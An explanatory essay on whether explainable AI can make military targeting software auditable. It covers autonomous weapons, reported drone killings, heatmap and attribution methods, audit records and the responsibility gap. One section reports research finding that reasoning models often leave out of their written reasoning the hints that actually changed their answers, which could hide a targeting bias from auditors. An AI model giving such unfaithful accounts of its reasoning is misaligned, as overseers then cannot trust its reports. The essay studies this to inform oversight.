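# Explainable AI in military decisions, and whether machines can encode moral judgement across cultures

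## What is the proposal, and what would it have to achieve?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a set of methods for making the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Officials and researchers have proposed it as a safeguard for military software that picks targets. If the software can show why it picked a target, people can check the choice and answer for it. *Autonomy in weapon systems*, the US Department of Defense directive that governs weapons with such software, includes a form of this proposal. Its 2023 version says the technology and data behind such a weapon must be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", wording that was not in the 2012 original. Scharre (2023), a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, traced the addition to deep learning, the technique of training large neural networks on examples. Deep learning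 took off in 2012 and often produces systems whose workings are hard to explain.

### Weapons that select targets and software that recommends them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, uses this definition, and its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes how these weapons work. After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors measure things such as heat, shape, speed, sound or radar signals, and it applies force when the readings fit a stored "target profile", such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. The user does not choose which object or person will trigger the strike, and probably will not know exactly when or where it will happen.

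States have not agreed on one definition, though the leading candidates are similar (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The American definition also depends on what the human operator does, however sophisticated the technology is. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Sari, 2026) compares it with the definition from the United Nations expert group that has been discussing rules for these weapons in Geneva, which covers systems that "identify, select, and engage" a target. An earlier draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), makes clear that a weapon still counts as autonomous if a human set the parameters of its targets in advance.

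A weapon can fit the ICRC's definition without using AI, as a landmine does. The close-in guns that warships use against incoming missiles also fit. These guns fire on radar readings while a crew member watches and can interrupt. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) adds the American Shrike and the Israeli Harpy, anti-radiation missiles that home in on the emissions of enemy radars. Such weapons have existed for decades and use little or no AI, because an engineer needs only a line or two to specify a radar signal in a given frequency band. Militaries have mostly confined them to targets such as missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians.

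A weapon that is autonomous only in other functions does not meet the definition. A drone that steers itself, or that stays locked on a tank its pilot has already chosen, is therefore not an autonomous weapon system. However, a drone's classification can change during a flight. Ukrainian firms sell modules that take over when jamming cuts the pilot's link, and Wood and colleagues note that such drones will often fly under human control while remaining able to finish an attack alone.

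A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets or actions for a human to decide on. Armed forces have used such software since the 1970s, starting with hand-written decision trees. Among current systems, Wood and colleagues single out Lavender, which the Israeli military uses to nominate people as targets. According to journalists who interviewed Israeli intelligence analysts, Lavender combines phone and messaging records, social media connections and frequent changes of address into a risk score for each person, and flags those with the highest scores for possible attack. Israel says that a human must approve any lethal action. Titan, an American example, is less well documented. It is a truck with on-board AI for targeting, and the US Army has received two.

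### Reported killings by autonomous drones

Unlike the Harpy, the weapons in recent news recognise targets with trained software. On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The New York Times reported that one drone, acting without any human control in flight, had caused the deaths, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises its findings. The drone flew in a group of about six. The aircraft carried cameras and Nvidia minicomputers that cost a few hundred dollars, but they had no antennas for contact with an operator and transmitted no radio signals. Investigators believe that an operator programs such a drone to fly to a place, such as a petrol station, where it picks a final target it has learned to recognise, such as a propane tank.

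This account comes from Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators, who belong to one side of the war. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones from the attacks, but their article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed people. The software may also not have been steering towards the people who died. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes that the drone failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. If so, it had selected a tank and killed bystanders.

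An earlier case involves soldiers, but the evidence for it is much thinner. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a Ukrainian test near Chasiv Yar in mid-2024, which became public only in June 2026. Ten drones reportedly cut their communications link, searched for targets with on-board AI and struck. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, at least two Russian soldiers died. The claim comes from one drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Ukraine has not confirmed the claim and officially maintains that it does not field such weapons.

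### Opacity, and the words for its remedies

A system is opaque when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output. The Harpy missile is easy to follow because it detects a signal of the right kind and dives at the source. Nobody writes such a rule for trained software. The makers of the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile, say that its software learned to find targets from more than 800,000 image frames, which Wood and colleagues calculate would be between about four and nine hours of video. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the outputs are right often enough. An engineer can read all of those numbers and still be unable to say why a particular image scored high. The ICRC adds that systems become more opaque when the software keeps learning after activation, and when many drones in a swarm react to one another.

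Several words for the remedy are used as if they meant the same thing, and an imagined strike helps show how they differ. Suppose a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds something to hit, patrols twenty kilometres of road for an hour with a target profile for mobile rocket launchers. It destroys a flatbed truck carrying irrigation pipes.

An explanation says why the system produced this output. It might state that the row of long tubes on the truck bed pushed the image's score above the threshold for a strike. Transparency is access to the system itself, which means that the army or an outside inspector can see the design, the training images, the test results and the threshold, even before a launch. Predictability is the ability to tell beforehand what the system will do, such as whether it would take pipes for launch tubes. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct afterwards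 which data, software, settings and people led to the outcome. For the truck, that means the software version, the last images from the camera, and the names of whoever set the threshold and whoever sent the munition over that road. An audit is an examination of the decision against a stated standard by someone other than its maker. The auditor would use all this material to judge whether destroying the truck was acceptable, since none of it answers that question by itself.

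A weapon can have some of these properties and lack others. Anyone who opens a landmine can see how it works, yet no one can predict who will step on it. Engineers may know a network's error rate well after testing it on thousands of images, even though nobody can explain any single error. In Zaporizhzhia, the investigators partly achieved traceability. The software in the wreckage was unencrypted, as *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) also reported, so they could view the terrain images that kept the drone on course and the kinds of target it had learned to attack. They could therefore tell what the drone would look for in general. They would need other records to establish why it dived where it did and who launched it, and Small Wars Journal warns that weapons without a data link may leave no operator logs or video.

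### The three rules on attacks

The obvious standard for an audit is international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict. Three of its rules apply to every attack. Each involves both questions of fact, which better sensors or records could help settle, and questions of evaluation, which require someone to weigh competing considerations.

Distinction is the rule that attackers may target only combatants and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. They also may not target fighters who are wounded or surrendering. Some objects, such as warships, are military by nature, but a truck is normally civilian and becomes a military objective only through its use or intended use. Its load, driver and destination are facts, but deciding whether the load contributes effectively enough to the enemy's military action to make the truck a lawful target takes some judgement.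 The ICRC holds that the legal definitions call for "context-specific and values-based assessments" that no formula can fully replace.

Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the anticipated military advantage. Suppose the truck really had been a rocket launcher, parked beside a bus queue. The number of people in the queue is a fact, and an engineer can estimate the reach of the blast. The advantage of destroying one launcher is harder to estimate, since it depends on what the launcher would have done next. Even with those estimates, no measurement would show how many deaths are "excessive" for that advantage, because civilian deaths and military advantage are different kinds of things.

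Precautions are the steps attackers must take to spare civilians. Attackers have to do what is feasible to verify the target, choose the means and timing least harmful to civilians, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. Whether a second camera was available and how long the truck would have stayed in view are questions of fact, but deciding how much risk to their own troops commanders must accept to wait for a clearer picture requires evaluation.

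Under all three rules, people must make the judgement, and with an autonomous weapon they have to make it early. On the ICRC's reading, each attack begins when a human activates the weapon, so a commander must assess at that moment every strike that might follow, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon stays active. Lawyers disagree about when such an attack begins. Someone might therefore want two explanations of the imagined strike: why the software scored the truck as a launcher, and why a commander thought it acceptable to send that software over a public road for an hour. XAI methods address the first, but the commander has to provide the second.

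### The argument for explanation as a safeguard

With these terms in place, the case for explainable weapons and targeting software comes down to four premises and a conclusion.

1. The system produces an explanation of why it selected or recommended the target.
2. The explanation is faithful, which means that it reports what actually produced the output.
3. Someone who is able to act on the explanation reads it.
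4. There is a standard by which to judge whether the reasons were good enough.

Therefore, people can audit the decision.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. Suppose the explanation for the truck highlights the tubes, but the score rose because the road surface resembled the one in the training images of launchers. Premise 2 would be false, and the engineers would correct the wrong fault. The requirements of premise 3 depend on the technology. With a decision-support system, the officer about to approve the strike can read the explanation, perhaps in time to stop it. With an autonomous weapon, no officer is there to read an explanation when the weapon selects a target. People can study its general behaviour before launch, but an explanation of this strike reaches them only afterwards, when they can ground the remaining munitions or open an inquiry but cannot save the driver.

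The conclusion is also modest. A decision that people can audit may still be a bad one, and finding fault with it in an audit does not settle who should be held responsible.

Premises 1 to 3 concern explanation, which engineers and psychologists can investigate with experiments. Premise 4 concerns moral judgement, where "reason" has a different meaning. Engineers who give the tubes as the reason for the strike are naming a cause, but an auditor who asks whether there was good reason to fire is asking whether the strike was justified. The auditor might ask, for example, whether a score of 0.8 was enough to destroy a vehicle on a road that farmers use, and a complete and faithful list of causes would not answer that. IHL supplies part of the standard, but it leaves people to apply words such as "excessive" and "feasible", and they may hold different views about what a life or a military advantage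 is worth. Some also doubt that a moral judgement can be correct or incorrect in the way that a reading of a number plate can. If they are right, an auditor with every record could assess the decision only against the wording of the law.

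## How do explanation methods work, and do they report the real reasons?

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran a four-year programme on explainable AI that ended in 2021. Ferreira (2023), in *Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence to the Ethics of Automated Warfare*, describes it as probably the most comprehensive military effort in the field. According to DARPA's summary of the programme, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, researchers aimed to create models that are easier to explain but still predict accurately, and to enable people to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" the AI systems they work with. Eleven teams built explainable systems, and another studied the psychology of explanation. The test problems came from two areas of military work: finding events of interest in mixed media,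 as intelligence analysts do, and controlling autonomous systems on simulated missions.

Neither aim includes faithfulness, but the second depends on it, because an unfaithful explanation gives an analyst no good reason to trust a system. DARPA's teams ran studies with about 12,700 participants to learn how explanations affect people, but people's reactions cannot show whether an explanation is true. Researchers have to compare the explanation with the model to find out, and how they can do so depends on the explanation method.

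### Models simple enough to read

Some models need no separate explanation because a person can follow the whole calculation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example from American criminal justice. The model predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that uses more than 130 factors and a secret formula.

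Nobody wrote the rules by hand. An algorithm searched through possible lists of rules for the one with the lowest value of

$$\text{error} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

where the error is the share of past cases that the list gets wrong and λ is the price of adding a rule. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Other algorithms build scoring systems in a similar way, by choosing a few factors and giving each a small whole number of points. In one that Rudin reproduces, a 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither of them under a local ordinance, gets a point for age and a point for the arrests. Two points correspond to a 73.1% risk of arrest within three years of release.

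The explanation of such a model is the calculation itself, so it is faithful. Readers can also see what the model leaves out. Rudin notes that COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and that many judges may not know this. An officer using a targeting score as short as such a model would notice if it left out, for example, whether a vehicle was carrying wounded people.

The usual objection to readable models is that they perform worse, but Rudin thinks this is largely a myth when the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age or number of arrests. Mohan (2022), in *Managing Expectations*, a brief on military XAI, calls this trade-off between readability and performance a "cardinal problem" of the field. DARPA assumed it from the start of its programme and illustrated it with a graph that was not based on data and had no units on its axes. When Rudin helped to predict failures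 in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The team gained more from interpreting the results, which exposed mistakes in the data. DARPA's managers eventually found some evidence that training a system to produce explanations can improve its performance.

This argument could apply to a system like Lavender, which scores people on inputs such as phone records and changes of address. But Rudin's evidence comes from courts, credit scoring and power grids, so only a comparison on targeting data could show whether a readable score would work as well as an opaque one. The argument is harder to apply to a drone's camera, because its inputs are pixels and no short list of rules about pixels would identify a rocket launcher. Engineers therefore usually train an opaque network for images and explain its outputs afterwards.

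### Heatmaps

A heatmap, or saliency map, colours the parts of an image that mattered most to the output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the score for "rocket launcher" would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Grad-CAM makes a similar calculation at a late stage of the network and produces a coarser map. Guided backpropagation also starts from the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network. RISE needs no access to the inside of the network. It repeatedly hides random parts of the image, records the score each time, and colours the regions that tend to be visible when the score is high.

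Rudin objects that a heatmap shows which part of an image the network uses but not how the network uses that part. In one of Rudin's examples, for a photograph of a dog, the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". Someone who saw only the husky map might conclude that the network had recognised a dog for good reasons. A map that highlights the tubes on the truck in the earlier example fits "rocket launcher" and "irrigation pipes" equally well. Rudin complains that researchers usually show only the map for the correct label, so an auditor should ask for the maps of the rejected labels too.

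Some heatmaps hardly depend on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, until none remained. A map that reflects what a network learned should change when those weights are replaced. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps did change, but maps from guided backpropagation, and from a combination of it with Grad-CAM, stayed the same. The results were mixed for Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one. Its maps still showed the outline of a bird after many layers had been randomized, although the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original.

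Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised the labels of more than 95% of their training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned what the digit looked like. The researchers suggest that such methods behave much like an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines in any image without a trained network. A neat outline around a tank looks like good evidence to a person, even if the network that classified the tank had learned nothing about what tanks look like.

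*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the check's results depend on the images used. The researchers used images with more than one object and trained different networks to go by different objects. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version of the check. Failing the original check therefore does not discredit a method for every task. A pass may not carry over either, so an army that wanted to rely on heatmaps of a drone's camera images would have to run the check on the drone's own network, with the kind of images it will process. Even then, the check can only identify bad maps, because nobody knows what the correct map for a real network would look like.

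Heatmaps are still useful for finding crude faults. Mohan mentions a classifier that recognised horses by the watermarks and copyright tags on their photographs. If a heatmap highlights a copyright tag, an engineer knows to check whether the network relies on it. The absence of a highlight is weaker evidence, because the network may still have used the tag.

### Feature attribution

Some software works with named inputs, or features, such as a vehicle's speed or its heat signature. A feature attribution method gives each feature a number for its contribution to one particular output. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, now one of the most common of these methods. It uses the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 as a way to share out a group's winnings among its members. Each member gets the average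 of what they add, over every order in which the group could assemble. For a model with n features, feature i gets

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here N is the set of all features, S is any group of features that does not include i, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the model's score when only the features in S are known. The term in square brackets is how much feature i adds to the score when it joins S, and the fraction is the share of orderings of all the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

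Suppose a classifier gives a vehicle a score of 0.90 for "military vehicle", based on its heat signature and its route. The score is 0.10 with neither feature known, 0.40 with heat alone and 0.20 with route alone. Adding heat first raises the score by 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30, and adding it second raises the score by 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70, so its average contribution is 0.50. Route adds 0.10 when it comes first and 0.50 when it comes second, so its average contribution is 0.30. The two contributions add up to 0.80, the difference between the final score and the starting score.

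A model cannot usually run with an input missing, however. To calculate the score with "heat alone", the software fills in the route from a set of reference cases, called the baseline, and averages the results. The first set of numbers might come from a baseline of all vehicles in the region. Suppose an analyst switches to vehicles seen on military supply roads, most of which follow routes much like this one. The vehicle, the classifier and the score of 0.90 remain the same, but the attribution changes:

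| | Baseline: all vehicles in the region | Baseline: vehicles on supply roads |
|---|---|---|
| Score with neither feature known | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Score with heat only | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Score with route only | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Score with both | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Contribution of heat | 0.50 | 0.675 |
| Contribution of route | 0.30 | 0.025 |

Route now contributes little to the explanation, because the vehicles in the new baseline share it. If an auditor suspects that the software marks people as targets for using a certain road, the first report supports the suspicion and the second seems to dismiss it, yet both calculations are correct. The first explains why this vehicle scored higher than the average vehicle in the region, and the second why it scored higher than the average vehicle on supply roads. Whoever chooses the baseline can therefore make a troubling factor look large or small without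 changing the software or the score. An auditor needs to know the baseline and why it was chosen, and should recalculate the attribution with other baselines. It would also help if the army fixed the baseline before the strike, so that knowing the outcome could not influence the choice.

Even with an agreed baseline, a large positive contribution from speed does not necessarily mean that the vehicle would have scored lower if it had driven more slowly. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this inference can be no better than guessing. Their theorem covers methods with two properties, both of which SHAP and Integrated Gradients have. The contributions must add up to the difference between the output and the baseline average, and if a model simply adds up separate effects of its features, each feature must get the contribution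 it would get on its own.

The theorem concerns a user who sees only the attribution and has to decide between two possibilities, such as whether the score rises or falls with speed near this vehicle's actual speed. Call the user's success rate on the models where it rises the sensitivity, and the success rate on those where it falls the specificity, each in the worst case. Then

$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

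A user who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin gets 0.5 on both, which already reaches the limit.

To see why, suppose a model's only input is speed, and it gives a vehicle a score of 0.90 against a baseline average of 0.10. The contributions have to add up to the difference, so speed gets 0.80, whether the score would rise or fall at higher speeds. The proof extends this to models with many features. A flexible enough model can behave in any way near the case in question and still receive the same attribution, because its behaviour on distant baseline cases can compensate.

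The theorem is a worst-case result, and it does not apply to simple models such as linear ones. Trained networks might be better behaved than the ones in the proof, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight standard data sets. They trained ten networks on each, took 20 test cases, and shifted one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction. They then compared the change in the output with what the attribution suggested. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing at predicting the direction of the change and at detecting whether the output was sensitive to the feature. Simpler methods, such as the plain gradient, could do better on tabular data, but on images every method was about as good as a guess. The image result is less damaging because the researchers treated each pixel as a separate feature, and auditors rarely care about one pixel.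 The tabular result matters more for software that scores people or vehicles on named inputs.

### Stand-in models and counterfactuals

Another approach is to build a simple model that imitates the opaque one. LIME, for example, fits a readable model to the opaque model's outputs for inputs close to the case being explained. Rudin argues that such explanations "must be wrong" somewhere, because a simple model that matched the opaque one everywhere could replace it. A simple model that agrees with the opaque one 90% of the time is wrong about it in the other 10% of cases, and the user may not know which.

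A model that reproduces another system's outputs may also do so for different reasons. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all beyond its correlation with other factors. Because age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, a stand-in model could use race to predict the scores well even if COMPAS never did. An auditor could similarly conclude that a targeting system uses ethnicity when it really uses place of residence.

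A brief statement about a model can be true despite Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong. For example, "The software never received the vehicle's colour" is much shorter than the model and can be perfectly accurate. Counterfactual explanations are also limited statements of this kind, each describing a small change to the input that would have reversed the result. In Rudin's example, a bank tells a rejected applicant that it would have approved the loan if they had owed $1,000 less. For the vehicle, the explanation might be that it would have scored 0.65 on the bypass, below a strike threshold of 0.80. Anyone with the software can check this by changing the route and running the classifier again. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly recommend defining the question precisely, then querying the model many times.

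A true counterfactual can still mislead by being selective. A cooler engine might also have brought the vehicle below the threshold, and it is not obvious whether a ten-degree drop is a smaller change than a two-kilometre detour. The designer decides how to measure the size of a change, and so influences which reason the officer sees. Rudin adds that knowing the smallest change does not help people who must combine the score with information from outside the database. An officer may have heard by radio that farmers are using the road that day, and the counterfactual does not show how far this should lower the score. After a strike, investigators can run the model again only if someone kept the exact software and inputs.

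### Reasons stated by language models

Large language models can give reasons in ordinary sentences, which makes their explanations the easiest for an officer to read. Ferreira describes methods that prompt a model to work in small steps, compare several options at each step and justify its choice before moving on. Writing out the steps also improves the answers on complex tasks. However, a language model generates its reasons like any other text, one likely word after another, so it can give a plausible reason that had no influence on the answer.

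Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested this at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another placed the answer in the question's metadata. If a model switched to the suggested answer when the hint was present, the hint had probably caused the switch, and a faithful account would mention it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, in 39%. When the hint presented the answer as information obtained through unauthorised access, Claude mentioned it 41% of the time and DeepSeek 19%. The accounts that left out the hint were longer on average than those that included it, so greater detail was not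 a sign of honesty.

Tests that use simple hints may make written reasoning look less reliable than it is. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, tried more complicated hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When the hint was complex enough that a model had to work through it in writing, the written reasoning nearly always revealed it. Models therefore seem to leave out mostly those reasons that they don't need to work through. A bias against a surname or a neighbourhood is one of these, so an auditor who reads a targeting assistant's written reasoning could still miss it.

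These models date from 2025 and later ones may behave differently, but an auditor can apply the same test to any of them. To test a targeting assistant, the auditor would present the same case twice, changing only the neighbourhood, and check whether the recommendation changes and whether the stated reasons mention the neighbourhood.

### Interpretable models for images

Rudin's answer to all these problems is to build interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones, even for images. The proposed network stores small parts of its training images, called prototypes. To classify a new image, it measures how similar the image's parts are to each prototype and adds up the weighted similarities for each class. One such network labelled a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because its head, throat and feathers resembled those of stored sparrows. The network actually uses these similarities to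 choose the label, and Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the opaque ones they are based on. A military version could show an officer the tubes on a truck next to a stored picture of launcher tubes.

However, the network's measure of similarity may not match the officer's. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, found that a network of this type could identify bird species with 85.7% accuracy when its prototypes were pieces of cars, compared with 87.2% when they were pieces of birds. The final sum is faithful, but the similarity scores that go into it come from an ordinary opaque network. An officer who sees two pictures of tubes side by side will assume that the network matched their shapes, but it may have matched their colours.

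Other designs build the heatmap into the model. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes one that passes the check guided backpropagation failed. Its maps changed greatly when the researchers randomised its weights, so they depend on what the model learned, but they still show only which parts of the image counted. Interpretable models thus explain a short score based on named inputs well, but for images they leave part of the calculation opaque.

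### A reconnaissance system with explanations at every layer

Military designers have proposed combining several of these methods. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper by the German sensor manufacturer HENSOLDT and the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes decision-support systems for three imagined scenarios. Each system has several layers of software, and the designers want an explanation for every layer.

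In the first scenario, a submarine scans the surface through its periscope. One network finds the vessels in the image and another classifies them as military or civilian. When the second network cannot classify a boat, a warning appears, and the officer clicks on it to see a heatmap for each label. A side panel shows the boat's distance, course and speed, and simulates what would happen if it were a warship or a fishing boat. The heatmap for the military label highlights something at the bow. The officer zooms in, recognises a whaling harpoon, and orders the submarine to dive to avoid a collision. The system logs each click for later review.

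In the second scenario, software monitors the area around a camp and flags unusual movements, and SHAP bar charts show how much speed, direction and other features contributed to each alarm. Close-up cameras then show that one group is children playing and that a truck elsewhere is carrying armed people. In the third scenario, a chat assistant tells an operator that an enemy vehicle is not an eligible target because it has stopped near a school. The designers suggest building the assistant from a structured database of military rules and a language model that looks up relevant documents. They acknowledge that language models lack interpretability. The operator could read the rule the assistant retrieved, but that would not prove the rule determined its answer.

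Explaining each layer separately can also miss errors passed from one layer to the next. The bar chart for an alarm might correctly attribute it to high speed, but the speed comes from an earlier layer. If that layer mistakenly joined the tracks of two vehicles, the chart correctly explains the score, but the movement being scored never happened. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB say that a system also needs transparency for the combination of layers, which they call "highly challenging".

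The white paper's evidence covers little of its design. The designers present results for only one photograph, of a whaling ship, which they selected to show that the submarine scenario is realistic. They trained a classifier on the 20 most common ship classes in a commercial database of warships. It gave the photograph 28% for "training ship", which they count as more or less civilian, and 20% for "patrol boat", which is military. They then used RISE to produce heatmaps, which they interpret as showing that the harpoon raised the military score and the rigging raised the civilian one.

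The two percentages are a poor guide to whether the classifier leaned towards "military" or "civilian". If the scores add up to 100%, as they normally do, the other 18 classes shared the remaining 52%, and many of those may have been warships. The heatmap is better evidence, since RISE hides parts of the image and records the effect. But it only highlights a region, and the designers identified the harpoon as the cause. The shape of the bow might have mattered just as much. They could have checked by painting out the harpoon and running the classifier again, but they don't report doing so, or testing the system with officers.

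## What would an audit of a lethal decision need?

In February 2024 an American airstrike on a parked car in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria that night. Later that month, its chief technology officer said that machine-learning software had helped to find them. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, asked whether AI had contributed to al-Rawi's death. Its *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that a spokesperson first answered that there was "no indication" of AI in the targeting process, and then that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes the officer had described.

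Explanation methods are useless to an investigator who cannot tell whether software was used in the decision. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and found none that examined the technology used to choose the target. A basic record of this would not be hard to create, since the US agency that analyses satellite imagery already has a standard notice for AI-generated intelligence products.

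### Records an investigator would need

Consider again the imagined loitering munition that took a truck of irrigation pipes for a rocket launcher. To reconstruct that strike, an investigator would want these records:

| Record | What an investigator could check with it |
|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | Whether a person looking at the same images would have seen a launcher |
| Source and date of each piece of intelligence, and of its last review | Whether the information was out of date when the commander relied on it |
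| Software version, with its training data and test results | Whether testers had already seen this fault, and which other weapons share it |
| Settings, such as the threshold, target profile, area and time limit | Whether someone had made the system too ready to strike |
| Output, confidence score and any warnings | What the system reported, and how strongly |
| What each operator saw, and for how long | Whether the operator had a real chance to notice a mistake |
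| Each authorisation, with a name and a time | Who could have prevented the strike, and what they knew |

If the army has kept the sensor data, the software and the settings, engineers can run the case again and calculate an explanation. They cannot test the faithfulness of a stored explanation if the army kept nothing else, because they have nothing to compare it with.

An audit would need to know how long the officer spent reviewing each target, which is easy to overlook. Airwars quotes an Israeli intelligence source who spent 20 seconds on each target from Lavender and reviewed dozens a day. A log with only the officer's name and approval wouldn't show whether the review took 20 seconds or an hour.

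Investigators also have to understand what they find. Arthur Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), treats understandability as dependent on the person as well as the system. An engineer may understand a weapon that baffles the officer who launches it. The study distinguishes understandability from predictability, and argues that people need different kinds of understanding at different stages of a weapon's life.

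### Audits before, during and after use

Before anyone uses a weapon, testers and lawyers can examine how it behaves in general. Kwik and van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, argue that opacity makes this review hard to complete. Under the standard they adopt, a weapon is unlawful if there is more than a remote possibility that it will perform unforeseeably. Testers can measure an error rate, but they cannot list every scene that a drone's camera will record, and real scenes may differ from the training images. Because no weapon has ever been perfectly accurate, reviewers need a figure for acceptable reliability, and Kwik and van Engers urge states to work one out.

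Reviewers can also approve a weapon with conditions, such as a ban on using it over roads with farm traffic. But the people who use the weapon have to know its limits. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. Its developers had focused too little on finding its weaknesses, so the operators did not know what to guard against.

Commanders have little time to look inside the software during an operation. Kwik and van Engers think it unrealistic to expect them to trace an algorithm when lives are at stake, and would rather give them clear instructions based on the earlier tests. Commanders can still check whether the software version is the one reviewed, the terrain is similar to what the reviewers had in mind, and the only countermeasures are ones the testers anticipated. A decision-support system also leaves them time to check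 the individual target, including how old the intelligence behind it is.

After an unlawful attack, international humanitarian law requires states to prevent a repetition, which may mean fixing or withdrawing every system that runs the same software. States therefore need investigators to find the technical cause. States must also prosecute the most serious violations. Investigators must then establish what particular people knew and intended, which they cannot do by analysing the software.

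### A flight recorder for robots

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017) that robots should carry the equivalent of an airliner's flight data recorder. The recorder would continuously store the robot's sensor readings and data about its internal state, so that investigators could find out how and why the robot caused an accident. "Black box" here means the recorder, although engineers also use the term for an opaque system.

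The proposal covers robots in general, and weapons raise extra difficulties. A loitering munition destroys itself when it hits its target. It could transmit its data by radio until that moment, but armies often want autonomy because the enemy is jamming radio signals. A toughened memory chip might survive the explosion, but it would lie in enemy territory. The software in the Zaporizhzhia wreckage was unencrypted, so Ukrainian investigators could read it. An army that wants to avoid this will encrypt the recording, and then only that army can read it.

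Decision-support systems are easier to equip with a recorder, because their logs can be stored on a server far from the explosion. However, a recorder that starts with the mission may start too late. It would capture a drone's camera images, but not why an analyst had entered the building in a database ten years earlier.

### The responsibility gap

Even with complete records, it might be unclear whom to blame. People normally hold a manufacturer or operator responsible for a machine because they could control it and foresee what it would do. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that a machine that keeps learning may behave in ways neither could predict, so it would be unjust to blame either.

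Robert Sparrow applied a similar idea to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon unless it is fair to hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. With an autonomous weapon, the only candidates are the designers, the commanding officer and the machine.
3. It is unfair to blame the designers if they warned users about the weapon's limits and it then made choices they had not programmed.
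4. It is unfair to blame the officer, whose orders do not determine which targets a truly autonomous weapon selects.
5. It makes no sense to blame the machine, because a machine cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.

Therefore, it is wrong to fight with such a weapon.

Premise 4 is the weakest for the weapons that exist today. The commander in the truck example chose the road, the hour and the target profile, and those choices largely settled which vehicles were at risk. Sparrow had far more independent machines in mind. Premise 1 is also demanding. A shell with a hidden manufacturing defect may kill people through nobody's fault, yet few would conclude that artillery is therefore wrong. Sparrow's defenders could reply that a defective shell is a rare breakdown, whereas an autonomous weapon chooses targets when it is working normally.

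### Failures that nobody could foresee

Kwik and van Engers reject the idea of holding the machine accountable, because IHL imposes its duties on people. They worry that the machine's opacity may also prevent courts from holding those people accountable.

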